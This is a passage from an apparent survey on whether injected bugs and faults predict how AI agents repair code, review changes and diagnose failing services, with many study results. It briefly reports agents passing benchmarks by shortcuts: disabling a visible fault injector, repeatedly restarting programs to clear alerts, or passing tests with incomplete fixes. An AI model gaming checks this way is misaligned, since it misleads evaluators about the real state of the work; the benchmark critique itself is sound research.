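Most mutants have one fault in one place, while real fixes often change code in several places. In SWE-bench Verified, 220 of the 500 fixes contain at least two separate blocks of changed lines. If agents have more trouble with bugs that need several changes, scores on a benchmark of single-place bugs will overstate how well they repair real ones.

Liu and colleagues sorted their contest bugs by the number of hunks and the number of lines in each. They counted a bug as repaired if any of their combinations of tool and cheap language model fixed it when the faulty lines were marked.

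| Fix | Bugs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| One line in one place | 251 | 78.5% |
| Several lines in one place | 226 | 50.0% |
| One line in each of several places | 67 | 58.2% |
| Several places, at least one with several lines | 96 | 50.0% |

The large drop, 20 to 28 points, is between one-line bugs and the other three groups. The differences among those three are small enough to be chance. The drop corresponds to the step from a typical mutant to a modest real bug. The table has no data on bugs that need larger fixes, because the study included only those with fixes of up to five lines.

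In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied coding agents on 404 real bugs, 372 from Java projects and 32 from SWE-bench Verified. Each bug's fix has at least two hunks. The agents received the bug report and could run the failing tests. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 repaired 92.8% of the bugs, and Codex with GPT-5 87.4%. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, which used smaller models, repaired 43.1% and 27.0%.

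| Where the developer's fix is | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 65 | 100% | 92% | 49% | 25% |
| Several methods in one file | 201 | 93% | 85% | 50% | 32% |
| Several files in one package | 72 | 88% | 90% | 26% | 19% |
| Distant files or packages | 51 | 92% | 92% | 35% | 24% |
| Scattered across the project | 15 | 87% | 73% | 33% | 13% |

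The table shows a less consistent fall in accuracy as bugs become more spread out than Nashid and colleagues describe. Claude Code and Codex both did better on bugs in distant files than on some more compact bugs. The last row has only 15 bugs, so Codex's 73% is 11 successes and four failures.

With the rows combined, Claude Code repaired 95% of single-file bugs, Codex 86%, Gemini CLI 50% and Qwen Code 30%. For bugs in several files, the figures were 89%, 89%, 30% and 20%. The two weaker agents' success rates were at least a third lower on multi-file bugs, Claude Code's was slightly lower, and Codex's was no lower. The choice between the two best agents also depends on the mix of bugs, because Claude Code is ahead on single-file bugs and level with Codex on the rest.

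Distance may also be the wrong thing to measure. Claude Code edited every file in the developer's fix for only 267 bugs, yet it repaired 375. So in at least 108 cases, it passed the tests without changing all the files the developer had changed. Either it found a more compact solution or the tests accepted an incomplete one. Twelve bugs were not repaired by any agent, and seven of those were in a single file.

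Nashid and colleagues also measure how much the edits in a fix differ from each other:

D = ln(n) × d

Here n is the number of hunks, and d is the average difference between pairs of hunks in wording, structure and file, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fix with three hunks and an average difference of 0.4 has D = 1.10 × 0.4 = 0.44. The bugs Claude Code repaired also had an average D of 0.44, while those it failed to repair averaged 0.62. A builder can easily raise n by combining several small bugs, but the agent can still repair each one separately. In a real fix with a high D, a change in one place may be correct only if the agent makes a different change somewhere else.

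### Repair by rewriting

An agent can sometimes pass a repair test without understanding the bug. If a function's name and description explain what it should do, the agent can remove the fault by deleting the code and rewriting it from scratch.

*What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (2026) examines this shortcut in code that describes digital circuits. Six models tried to produce correct versions of 274 faulty designs that language models had written, working either from the specification and the faulty code or from the specification alone. Their success rates with the specification alone ranged from 8.5 points lower to 18.3 points higher than with both. If the models had been diagnosing the fault, they should have done much worse without the faulty code.

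Shibaev and colleagues' results suggest that the shortcut of rewriting a broken method from a description works in ordinary software too. They tested eight commercial models on the same 359 Django methods in two ways. In one test, the model wrote the method from a description, without seeing any version of it. In the other, it had to find and correct a broken version. All eight models did better at writing. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 88.0% of the time at writing and 78.3% at repair, and Gemini 3 Pro 86.4% and 61.0%. The comparison is not exact, because only the repair test required the model to work out which method was broken. But the writing scores mean that a model that could find the broken method and rewrite it from a good description would repair most of these bugs.

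How an agent fixed a bug matters here, even if users care only that the code works, because rewriting a function suits injected bugs better than many real ones. Injected bugs are often confined to one short function with a clear purpose. Rewriting one function will not help if the fault is a wrong assumption shared by two distant modules, or if the description of what the code should do is wrong. Rewriting a long function may also break behaviour that no test checks.

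*What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* recommends reporting the score a model achieves from the specification alone, without the faulty code. For coding agents, the evaluator could remove the faulty function, keep its description, and ask the agent to rewrite it. If an agent repairs 80% of the bugs and correctly rewrites 75% of the removed functions, rewriting could account for nearly all of its repairs. The repair score is then little evidence that the agent diagnosed the bugs, though it may have diagnosed every one it repaired. If it correctly rewrites only 20% of the functions, it must have learned something from the faulty code in most of its successful repairs.

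### Correcting for the mix of bugs

If a benchmark has too many bugs of one type, an evaluator can reweight the results. Take a hypothetical agent that repairs 90% of local bugs and 50% of spread-out ones. On a benchmark in which 90% of the bugs are local, it scores

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

If half of a company's own bugs are local and half are spread out, the agent should repair

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

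The general formula is

R = Σ wₖrₖ

where wₖ is the share of the company's bugs that belong to type k, rₖ is the agent's success rate on that type, and the shares add up to 1.

Reweighting can also change how agents rank. Suppose a second hypothetical agent repairs 88% of local bugs and 60% of spread-out ones. It scores 85.2% on the benchmark, slightly below the first agent, but should repair 74% of the company's bugs, four percentage points more than the first agent.

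The correction matters most for agents whose success varies most by bug type. At the success rates in Nashid and colleagues' study, changing the mix from 90% single-file bugs to half single-file and half multi-file would lower Gemini CLI's score from 48% to 40%, but Claude Code's only from 94% to 92%.

Reweighting doesn't work if a bug type is missing from the benchmark, because there is then no success rate to weight. If a type is rare, its success rate is imprecise. If the hypothetical benchmark has 100 bugs, only ten are spread out, and the agent's 50% means five successes in ten attempts. The margin of error is about six points on the original 86%, but about 16 points on the reweighted 70%. To reduce it, the company would need more spread-out bugs in the benchmark.

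The company also has to know its own mix of bugs, but a bug tracker lists only the ones somebody noticed. The company has to sort both sets of bugs by the same rule, based on the fix rather than the change that caused the bug.

The most serious difficulty is that injected and real bugs of the same type may not be equally hard to repair. If the hypothetical agent repairs only 30% of real spread-out bugs, its true success rate on the company's bugs is 60%, not the corrected figure of 70%. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such differences can be large. Their SWE-at-Scale bugs were in the same files as the real ones and changed a similar number of lines, yet Qwen3.8-Flash scored 44% on them and 97% on SWE-bench Verified. Reweighting by location or size would leave most of that gap. To check the success rate for a type, the company has to test the agent on real bugs of that type, and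 if it has enough of them, it can use the rate on those bugs instead of the rate on injected ones.

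## Injected bugs as a test of code review

An agent that repairs code starts from a bug report or a failing test, which shows that something is wrong. A code reviewer gets a proposed change and has to decide whether it contains a bug at all. Two rates measure the reviewer's errors. The false acceptance rate is the share of buggy code that it judges correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct code that it judges buggy.

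Neither the false acceptance rate nor the false rejection rate means much without the other, because a reviewer can bring the first to zero by rejecting every change, or the second to zero by approving every change. Planted bugs help measure only the false acceptance rate, since the evaluator has to count false rejections on code without a planted bug. The bugs discussed here are accidental, and they differ from deliberate sabotage because a saboteur chooses the fault to get past the reviewer.

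### Twelve models on the same 42 hardware designs

The most careful comparison of real and injected bugs in review is *RTLReviewBench*, which covers hardware. Yasir Mahmud gave 12 models short modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, along with each module's specification. Each module had one version that passes its tests and one that fails them. The models saw one version at a time, without a simulator or other tools, and either answered "correct" or "buggy" or abstained.

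The main set has 114 designs. In 97 of them, the buggy version is a failed attempt by a Qwen2.5-Coder model to write the module, and engineers wrote the other 17 faults by hand. For 42 of the designs, the set also has a mutant of the correct version, so Mahmud could compare a real bug and an injected one in the same circuit. The table gives each model's errors out of 42. The last two columns cover the same correct modules, which the models reviewed once alongside the real bugs and once alongside the mutants.

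| Model | Real bugs missed | Mutants missed | Correct modules rejected (real-bug run) | Correct modules rejected (mutant run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
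| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 | 23 | 23 |
| All | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) | 111 of 504 (22.0%) | 104 of 504 (20.6%) |

The models missed real bugs about three times as often as mutants. Llama accounts for a third of the missed real bugs, but the other models together still missed 19 real bugs and only five mutants. None of them missed more than three bugs of either kind, so the result describes the group rather than any single model. The false rejection rate hardly changed, as expected, since the correct modules were the same.

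Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to spot because a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a model's failed attempt is a whole module that it wrote to look right. On a slightly larger set of 50 mutants, the models missed 5% of those that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, which is close to the rate for real bugs, but none of those that swapped one logical operator for another. The choice of mutation rules could therefore affect how closely the miss rate for mutants matches the rate for real bugs.

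The level claim fails here, and the evidence for the ranking claim is limited. When the models are ranked by overall accuracy, 59 of the 66 pairs are in the same order with mutants as with real bugs. Most of that agreement is automatic, because half of each score comes from the same correct modules, and that half contains most of the errors. Llama misses the most bugs in both sets, and the other 11 models are too close to rank on that measure.

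The real bugs in this comparison all come from Qwen2.5-Coder, an old and fairly weak model, and most of the reviewers are much stronger. Mistakes by a current model or an experienced engineer might be harder to spot, in which case the mutants would understate the risk by more than a factor of three. The modules are also short (6 to 134 lines). Many of the correct versions are public, so some reviewers may have recognised them.

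### Errors in the answer key

The main set originally had 120 designs. Mahmud removed six after finding that their "buggy" versions had no logical fault and failed only because of how the simulator handles time. Three contained explicit delays that made the output lag behind the test's clock, and the other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation. These six designs are the hardware counterpart of equivalent mutants. All 12 models judged one of the six correct, which counted as 12 missed bugs under the answer key.

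Those six designs accounted for 59 of the 118 missed bugs in the original set. Removing them lowered the false acceptance rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. Without the audit, real bugs would have looked almost twice as hard to catch. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, the source of most of the designs, reports a related problem in which simulation wrongly disagreed with a formal proof of equivalence, almost always because of the circuit's reset or first clock cycle.

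The answer key also wrongly labeled one module as correct. The module passed its tests but contradicted its own specification. All 12 models rejected it, and the benchmark counted each rejection as a false alarm.

A reviewer can also get credit for flagging a buggy module without understanding the bug. Mahmud had two other models check the explanations for all 1,309 buggy modules that reviewers had flagged, and a third settle disagreements. About 94% of the explanations identified the actual fault. Llama flagged 74% of the buggy modules but explained only 41% of them correctly. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both objected to legal syntax and never mentioned the bug. An evaluator who plants a bug knows what it is, and can require the reviewer to name it.

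### What the error rates mean for 1,000 changes

Half of the modules in this experiment are buggy, but most changes a reviewer sees in practice are correct. If a team submits 1,000 changes, 50 of them buggy, a reviewer with the average error rates from the 42 designs would miss about three buggy changes at the rate for real bugs (5.6%) and about one at the rate for mutants. It would also reject 22% of the 950 correct changes, which is 209 false alarms, whichever kind of bug the evaluator used.

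| | 50 buggy changes, real-bug rate | 50 buggy changes, mutant rate | 500 buggy changes, real-bug rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 3 | 1 | 28 |
| Bugs caught | 47 | 49 | 472 |
| False alarms | 209 | 209 | 110 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 18% | 19% | 81% |

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right is

P = b(1 − a) / (b(1 − a) + (1 − b)r)

where b is the share of changes that are buggy, a is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate. When b is small, nearly all the alarms come from correct code, so P depends mainly on r.

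A test set in which half the changes are buggy hides the fact that a larger share of alarms are false when bugs are rarer. On such a test set, the average reviewer gets 86% of the answers right, and about four in five of its alarms are real. With the same error rates but only 5% of changes buggy, about four in five of its alarms are false. Developers who get that many false alarms may stop reading the reviewer's alarms and miss the real bugs it flags.

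The share of changes that are buggy can also affect which reviewer a team should prefer. On the full set of 114 designs, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the bugs and rejected 1.8% of the correct modules, while Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none and rejected 13.2%. If half of 1,000 changes are buggy, Gemini would catch about 18 more bugs than Claude and raise 57 more false alarms. If only 50 are buggy, it would catch about two more bugs and raise 108 more false alarms, which a team that builds aircraft software might still accept.

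Small changes to the instructions can matter more than the choice between real bugs and mutants. By default, the models gave a verdict first and then a short reason. When Mahmud told GPT-4.1 to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step before giving a verdict, its false rejection rate fell from 59% to 19%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. That seven-point increase is larger than the four-point gap between real bugs and mutants, so a fair comparison has to use the same instructions for both.

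### CriticGPT and bugs that people inserted

An earlier comparison of injected bugs with naturally occurring ones found the opposite difference in difficulty. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors produced most of its training data by adding subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code, then describing each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers tested CriticGPT on bugs inserted this way and on ChatGPT's own mistakes.

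The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot than the natural ones, and more severe on average. Both sets had been filtered in ways that explain much of the difference. The researchers gave the contractors a model that criticised code and asked them to check that the model missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. This favoured inserted bugs that were hard to find, whereas natural bugs were included only if a person had already noticed them. Mutants go through neither filter, so this result does not conflict with the one from hardware.

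The inserted bugs also made the models look better relative to people. Raters preferred models' critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. Without an extra search step, CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

McAleese and colleagues attribute this to CriticGPT being more cautious and having had less training overall. CriticGPT also did better on natural bugs than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training. But CriticGPT trained mainly on inserted bugs, as the repair tool SelfAPR trained on artificial ones, and this probably helped it more on inserted bugs than on natural ones. The researchers list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation.

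### A large gap with several possible causes

In a more recent study of ordinary software, *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on 100 injected bugs and 50 real pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of reported problems that are right with the share of known bugs found, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on both sets, but it scored 0.847 on the injected bugs and only 0.066 on the real pull requests.

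| Model | Injected bugs | Real pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 |

Minimax came second on injected bugs and last on real ones, and only six of the ten pairs of models rank in the same order on both. But the scores on real pull requests are so close to zero that the ranking there may be mostly chance.

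The gap cannot be due only to how the bugs arose. The median injected change is five lines long, and the median real change is 117. No injected change is longer than 40 lines, so the study cannot separate the effect of length from that of realism. The labels for the real set are also doubtful. The researchers took pull requests that fixed bugs and automatically labeled the code each fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. The models therefore seem to have been reviewing fixes, and could score only by objecting to code that the fix was removing.

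A second result suggests that this setup explains much of the gap. Kumar and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on an independent benchmark of 50 real pull requests, for which people had chosen the comments a good review should contain. The model scored 0.364, more than five times its score on their own real set.

### Real bugs in the changes that introduced them

A fairer test gives the reviewer the change that introduced the bug. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that built SWE-smith, made 1,000 such tasks from 98 open-source projects for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, somebody reported the bug later, and the researchers traced the fix back to the change that introduced it. They did not tell the agent that there was a bug.

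Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in one of its five most serious comments in 71.9% of the tasks. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those that people found later. Bugs that human reviewers miss are apparently harder for agents to find too. Sets of injected bugs probably contain few of these, because they are usually limited to bugs that make a test fail.

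Agents also did much better when the bug could be seen from the changed lines alone. After adjusting for other factors, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching such a bug were 2.6 times as high. About 46% of the bugs in the open-source projects were visible in this way, compared with 23% in two large private codebases at one company. Agents' success rates were up to 25 points lower on the private codebases. A mutant is nearly always visible in the line it changes, so a benchmark of mutants is more like the easier open-source bugs than the bugs in the private code.

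Another benchmark of real bugs appears to give a very different result. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified back to the changes that introduced them. The best of the nine systems tested detected about a third, even though the researchers had already used a model to discard bugs that seemed impossible to infer from the code.

The two benchmarks agree more closely when the model and the type of bug are the same. People reported every bug in SWE-bench Verified after it had entered the project. GPT-5 mini found 33.4% of bugs of that type in Yang and colleagues' test and 33.7% in Pereira and colleagues'. The tools and projects differ, so the closeness is partly luck, but it suggests that most of the difference between 72% and 33% comes from newer models and easier bugs. Yang and colleagues found that the best score rose from 47.7% to 71.9%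 between February and July 2026, so any comparison between injected and real bugs has to use models of the same age.

### Finding and repairing bugs without a report

In some benchmarks, the agent must both find the bug and repair it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Active-SWE, a benchmark made from real bug fixes in 87 projects. The agent gets the files that the developers later changed and instructions to look for serious bugs and repair them, but not the issue report.

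The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 20.0% of the 400 tasks. On a smaller set, the researchers tested the same agents with and without the report:

| Model | Resolved with a report | Resolved without a report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | 17% |

The two models score equally well when they are told what is wrong, but their scores differ by nine points when they have to find the problem themselves. A repair score, on either real or injected bugs, would not have revealed that difference.

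Even these tasks help the agent considerably, because the list of files narrows its search. GLM-5.2 resolved 15% of a set of tasks when it had only the right files, 10% when the researchers added 20 others, and 2.5% when it had to search the whole project. All the tasks contain a known bug, so they measure how often an agent misses bugs, but not how it behaves when there is no bug.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) removed the hint about files. They took 20 projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs already present that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They asked agents to find as many bugs as possible in the old code. An agent that searched a whole project in one session found under 1% of the known bugs, so the researchers divided each project into small groups of files and ran a separate session for each group.

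With that arrangement, the best of ten models found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. At most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched one of those bugs. Agents that found more of the known bugs mostly did so by reporting more bugs in total.

The agents also reported different types of bug from those maintainers fixed. The table gives some of the types with the largest differences.

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' reports |
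|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled special value, such as an empty input | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 4.5% | 1.1% |

Agents over-report wrong arithmetic or comparisons more than any other type of bug, and mutation rules produce this type most readily. The types that agents under-report mostly involve something the programmer left out. A benchmark of mutants would therefore consist largely of bugs that agents already look for, and would include few of the omissions that maintainers spend much of their time fixing. Paina and colleagues did not test injected bugs, so they cannot show how much this would raise agents' scores.

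The difference may reflect the maintainers as much as the agents. Maintainers fix what users complain about, and a wrong comparison that affects one rare input may go unnoticed for years. About 11% of the bugs that maintainers fixed appear only in a particular environment, and 4% require someone to look at the output. Both shares are much lower among the agents' reports, since the agents mainly read code.

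Matching the proportions of bug types would not solve the problem, because an evaluator who plants the right number of missing branches could still plant the ones that agents tend to notice. Within a single type, reports from repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes.

### Genuine bugs that nobody planted

A panel of models reviewed a sample of the reports that matched no known bug in PROBE and judged that 84% described real bugs. The panel had to demonstrate each bug on realistic input. A person who checked some of the same reports agreed with the panel 93% of the time, excluding cases that either found inconclusive. So an agent with 8% precision by the answer key may be right about 85% of the time. Many of the extra bugs may not matter much, since Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would leave more than two thirds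 of the valid ones unfixed for at least ten years.

The same thing happens when an evaluator plants bugs in ordinary software, because the software already has bugs. Mills's estimate depended on testers finding those native bugs, but a review benchmark usually treats the original code as correct. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which plants security holes in code from GitHub, acknowledges that it marks a model wrong for reporting a real hole that was already in the code.

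Unnoticed bugs in the original code penalise good reviewers most. Suppose an evaluator uses 100 original files as examples of correct code, but ten of them contain such bugs. One reviewer misses all ten and wrongly objects to five of the sound files, so its measured false rejection rate is 5%. Another finds all ten and wrongly objects to only two sound files, but its measured rate is 12%, so the benchmark ranks the better reviewer lower.

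Counting only recorded bugs penalizes some agents more than others. When human experts examined the valid bugs that agents had found in Active-SWE tasks, 48% of those found by Claude Opus 4.8 had been recorded, compared with 16% for GLM-5.2 and 10% for GPT-5.5.

One way to avoid the problem is to count only whether the reviewer found the known bug, but an agent can then raise its score by reporting everything it can think of. Yang and colleagues count only the first few comments because developers have limited time to read them, which also makes padding less useful. Pereira and colleagues add a second score for the share of comments that are useful, including correct reports of other bugs. On their benchmark, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs. Usefulness is difficult to judge, though: when three expert developers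 labelled the same 60 comments, agreement between pairs ranged from 48% to 75%.

Judging whether a reported bug is real is less subjective when the agent must provide evidence. Li and colleagues had each agent write a test that fails on the original code and passes after the agent's repair. In 75% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 produced such a test for every bug it claimed, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65.5%. A bug without such a test may still be real, since some bugs are hard to reproduce.

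Planted bugs allow another check, because the evaluator has the same code with and without the bug. If the reviewer makes the same complaint about both versions, the complaint is about something other than the planted bug, and the evaluator can have a person examine it instead of marking it wrong. A complaint made only about the broken version is good evidence that the reviewer noticed the change.

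The hardware results show why it helps to test a reviewer on both the buggy and the correct version of each module. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged nearly the same number of the 114 buggy modules (112 and 110), but GPT-4.1 also rejected more than half of the correct ones. As a result, it judged both versions correctly for only 46 designs, compared with 108 for Claude. An evaluator can make the same check with a real bug and its fix, as long as the fix changed nothing else.

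## Injected failures as a test of agents that diagnose running systems

After code is reviewed and released, site reliability engineers monitor the running service, work out why it has slowed down or stopped, and get it working again. Several companies now sell agents for this job, and evaluators test these agents by breaking a working system on purpose.

The evaluator usually sets up a small online application, such as a mock shop or ticket office, and simulates its customers. The application consists of microservices, separate programs that each do one job and call each other over a network. After the evaluator breaks something, the agent can look at metrics (measurements such as processor use), logs (messages that the programs write) and traces (records of each request's path through the services). In one problem from *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator sets the wrong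 network port for the service that handles users. The agent passes the diagnosis test if it identifies the incorrect port as the fault, and the mitigation test if the application recovers. Many older benchmarks supply only recorded data, so they can score a diagnosis but not a repair.

### Faults that survive testing

Dependability researchers, who study how systems cope with faults, have injected software faults for decades to test whether a system keeps working when one component goes wrong. For this purpose, an injected fault is representative if it resembles a residual fault, one that remains after testing.

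*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013) reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems using G-SWFIT, a leading injection technique. Regression tests, which developers rerun after each change, consistently caught up to 72% of the injected faults. The researchers counted these faults as unrepresentative because they probably would not have reached users. The share varied by file and function. The researchers also trained classifiers to remove such faults automatically.

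The share also varies between experiments. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues injected more than 40,000 faults into a database system and ran its real test suite two million times (*Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, 2010). They concluded that testing would realistically have caught 15% of the faults.

This filter is the reverse of the one in SWE-smith and similar repair benchmarks, which need a failing test to grade the repair. An operations benchmark can use faults that no test catches, because the evaluator can check whether the service has recovered.

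A set of faults that escape the tests can still be incomplete. In *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection*, Madeira, Costa and Vieira (2000) compared real software faults with those that an injection tool called Xception could produce, and found that the tool could not emulate about 44% of the real ones. Removing unrepresentative faults from such a tool's output would not add the missing kinds, so the coverage claim would still be false.

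### Simple rules on older benchmarks

If an injected fault is too obvious, an evaluator cannot tell a sophisticated diagnostic method from a crude one. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, tested for this problem with a deliberately crude method, SimpleRCA (RCA stands for root cause analysis). SimpleRCA raises an alert when a service's metrics leave their normal range, its responses become several times slower, or its logs contain unusually many words such as "ERROR". It then identifies the service with the most alerts as the root cause.

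They compared SimpleRCA with the published results of more advanced methods on 11 injected datasets. The table shows how often each method's first choice was correct. The last column gives the share of cases in which only the broken service showed strong symptoms.

| Dataset | Advanced method | Its accuracy | SimpleRCA | Symptoms only in the broken service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE2-OB | BARO | 14% | 47% | 59% |
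| RE2-TT | BARO | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| RE2-SS | BARO | 14% | 24% | 60% |
| RE3-OB | BARO | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| RE3-TT | BARO | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| RE3-SS | BARO | 0% | 83% | 83% |
| Nezha-TT | Nezha | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Nezha-OB | Nezha | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Eadro-TT | Eadro | 99% | 81% | 75% |
| Eadro-SN | Eadro | 97% | 83% | 50% |
| AIOps-2021 | ART | 72% | 63% | 63% |

SimpleRCA did better on seven datasets and worse on four. Six of its seven wins were against BARO, which uses only metrics, while SimpleRCA also uses logs and traces. BARO had the right service among its top three choices in 82% to 93% of cases, close to SimpleRCA's figures on most of those datasets. The results show that simple rules are competitive with advanced methods, but not that they beat them in general.

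The last column explains much of SimpleRCA's success. If only one service shows strong symptoms, a method that picks the service with the most alerts will usually be right. In six of the 11 datasets, the share of such cases equals SimpleRCA's accuracy to the nearest percentage point. Of all 737 cases, 68% were of this kind. In another 18%, no service showed strong symptoms, which may make the fault nearly impossible to locate. Another service showed stronger symptoms than the broken one in only 14% of cases, and in those a method had to trace the problem back to its source.

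Fang and colleagues then built a harder benchmark on Train Ticket, a mock ticketing system with 50 services. They injected 9,152 faults of 31 types, but 84% had no effect that a user would notice. Some put too little strain on the processor or memory, and others changed code that the simulated customers' requests never ran. They kept 1,430 cases in which requests failed more often or became much slower.

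On these cases, the 11 advanced methods averaged 21%. MicroRCA scored highest, at 37%, while BARO scored 36% and SimpleRCA 28%. Eadro fell from at least 97% on the older datasets to 16%. Fang and colleagues attribute its earlier scores largely to similar patterns in its training and test data. The repair tool SelfAPR had a similar advantage on artificial bugs.

The ranking changed too. BARO did worse than SimpleRCA on all six older datasets on which both were tested, but on the new benchmark its first choice was correct more often. SimpleRCA was still more likely to have the right service among its top five choices on that benchmark (80% versus 58%), so the ranking also depends on how the evaluator scores the answers.

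Since the new faults are injected too, this comparison cannot show which benchmark better predicts performance on real incidents. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of faults may not match production. They also cite *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice System based on Causal Inference* (2024) as evidence that results on synthetic data do not reliably predict results on real-world systems. But that study compared synthetic datasets with data from three benchmark microservice systems, not with data from production incidents.

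### Faults that leave something to repair

Many operations benchmarks break the system with chaos-testing tools, which engineers normally use to check that a service can survive disruption. Such a tool might drop network packets, shut down programs or overload a processor. Clark and colleagues object that these tools create the symptoms of a fault without a defect. If a tool is dropping a service's packets, no setting or line of code needs correcting, so the only way to remove the cause is to stop the tool.

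They report that one earlier benchmark, MicroRemed, takes all its faults from a chaos-testing tool, and that another, ITBench, does so in six of its 36 reliability scenarios. In ITBench and AIOpsLab, the injector runs as a visible program that an agent can find and disable. Disabling it restores the service, but the agent has found part of the test setup rather than a fault in the service. Agents can also pass eight of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems by repeatedly restarting programs, which clears the alert without fixing the defect.

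The objection applies more to repair than to diagnosis. Real networks drop packets too, and an agent that traces slow responses to packet loss has done useful work even if it can't fix the cause.

SREGym runs 90 problems on live systems and mostly creates defects that last until someone fixes them. For example, the evaluator can remove a setting that a service needs, change a database password so other services can't log in, or install a faulty version of the application. SREGym hides the injection machinery from the agent and checks the state of the system, not just whether the alerts have stopped.

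Some of SREGym's faults still depend on a hidden switch. To imitate a failing disk, SREGym makes the operating system return errors when programs try to read files. As with a real broken disk, there is no faulty setting to correct, and an engineer would have to replace the disk or work around it.

Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, with three runs per problem. The table shows how often an agent both diagnosed the problem correctly and restored the service.

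| Agent and model | 34 problems from earlier benchmarks | 43 new problems with similar failures | 13 problems with new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The three stronger combinations scored 33 to 46 points lower on the new kinds of failure than on the problems from earlier benchmarks. High scores on the earlier problems would therefore have been a poor guide to how these agents handle new failures such as a failing disk. In nine runs on the disk problem, no agent identified the cause or suggested checking the disk. Most blamed the application for handling errors badly or dropping connections.

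Other new problems involve metastable failures, which are set off by a brief disturbance and then sustain themselves. In one, the evaluator configures services to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a short burst of processor load makes requests time out. The retries add traffic, which causes more timeouts even after the burst has ended. Agents often found one of the contributing settings in such problems, but never explained how the causes interacted.

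The last column of the table covers too few runs to rank the agents. Claude Code's 28.2% is 11 successes in 39 runs, and Stratus's 17.9% with the same model is 7 in 39. When Clark and colleagues added unrelated minor disturbances, which should make problems harder, Claude Code's successes on these 13 problems rose from 11 to 19. Across all 90 problems, the same disturbances lowered its success rate from 60.7% to 53.7%.

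An agent can also restore service without finding the cause of the failure. Without added disturbances, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the service in 62% of the runs in which its diagnosis was wrong. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy. In other runs it saw that the problem had persisted and tried something else. Coding agents could similarly repair a function by rewriting it from its description. A company that only wants its service back may not mind, but an agent that restarts a program without finding the defect may have to restart it again the next day.

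### Several faults at once

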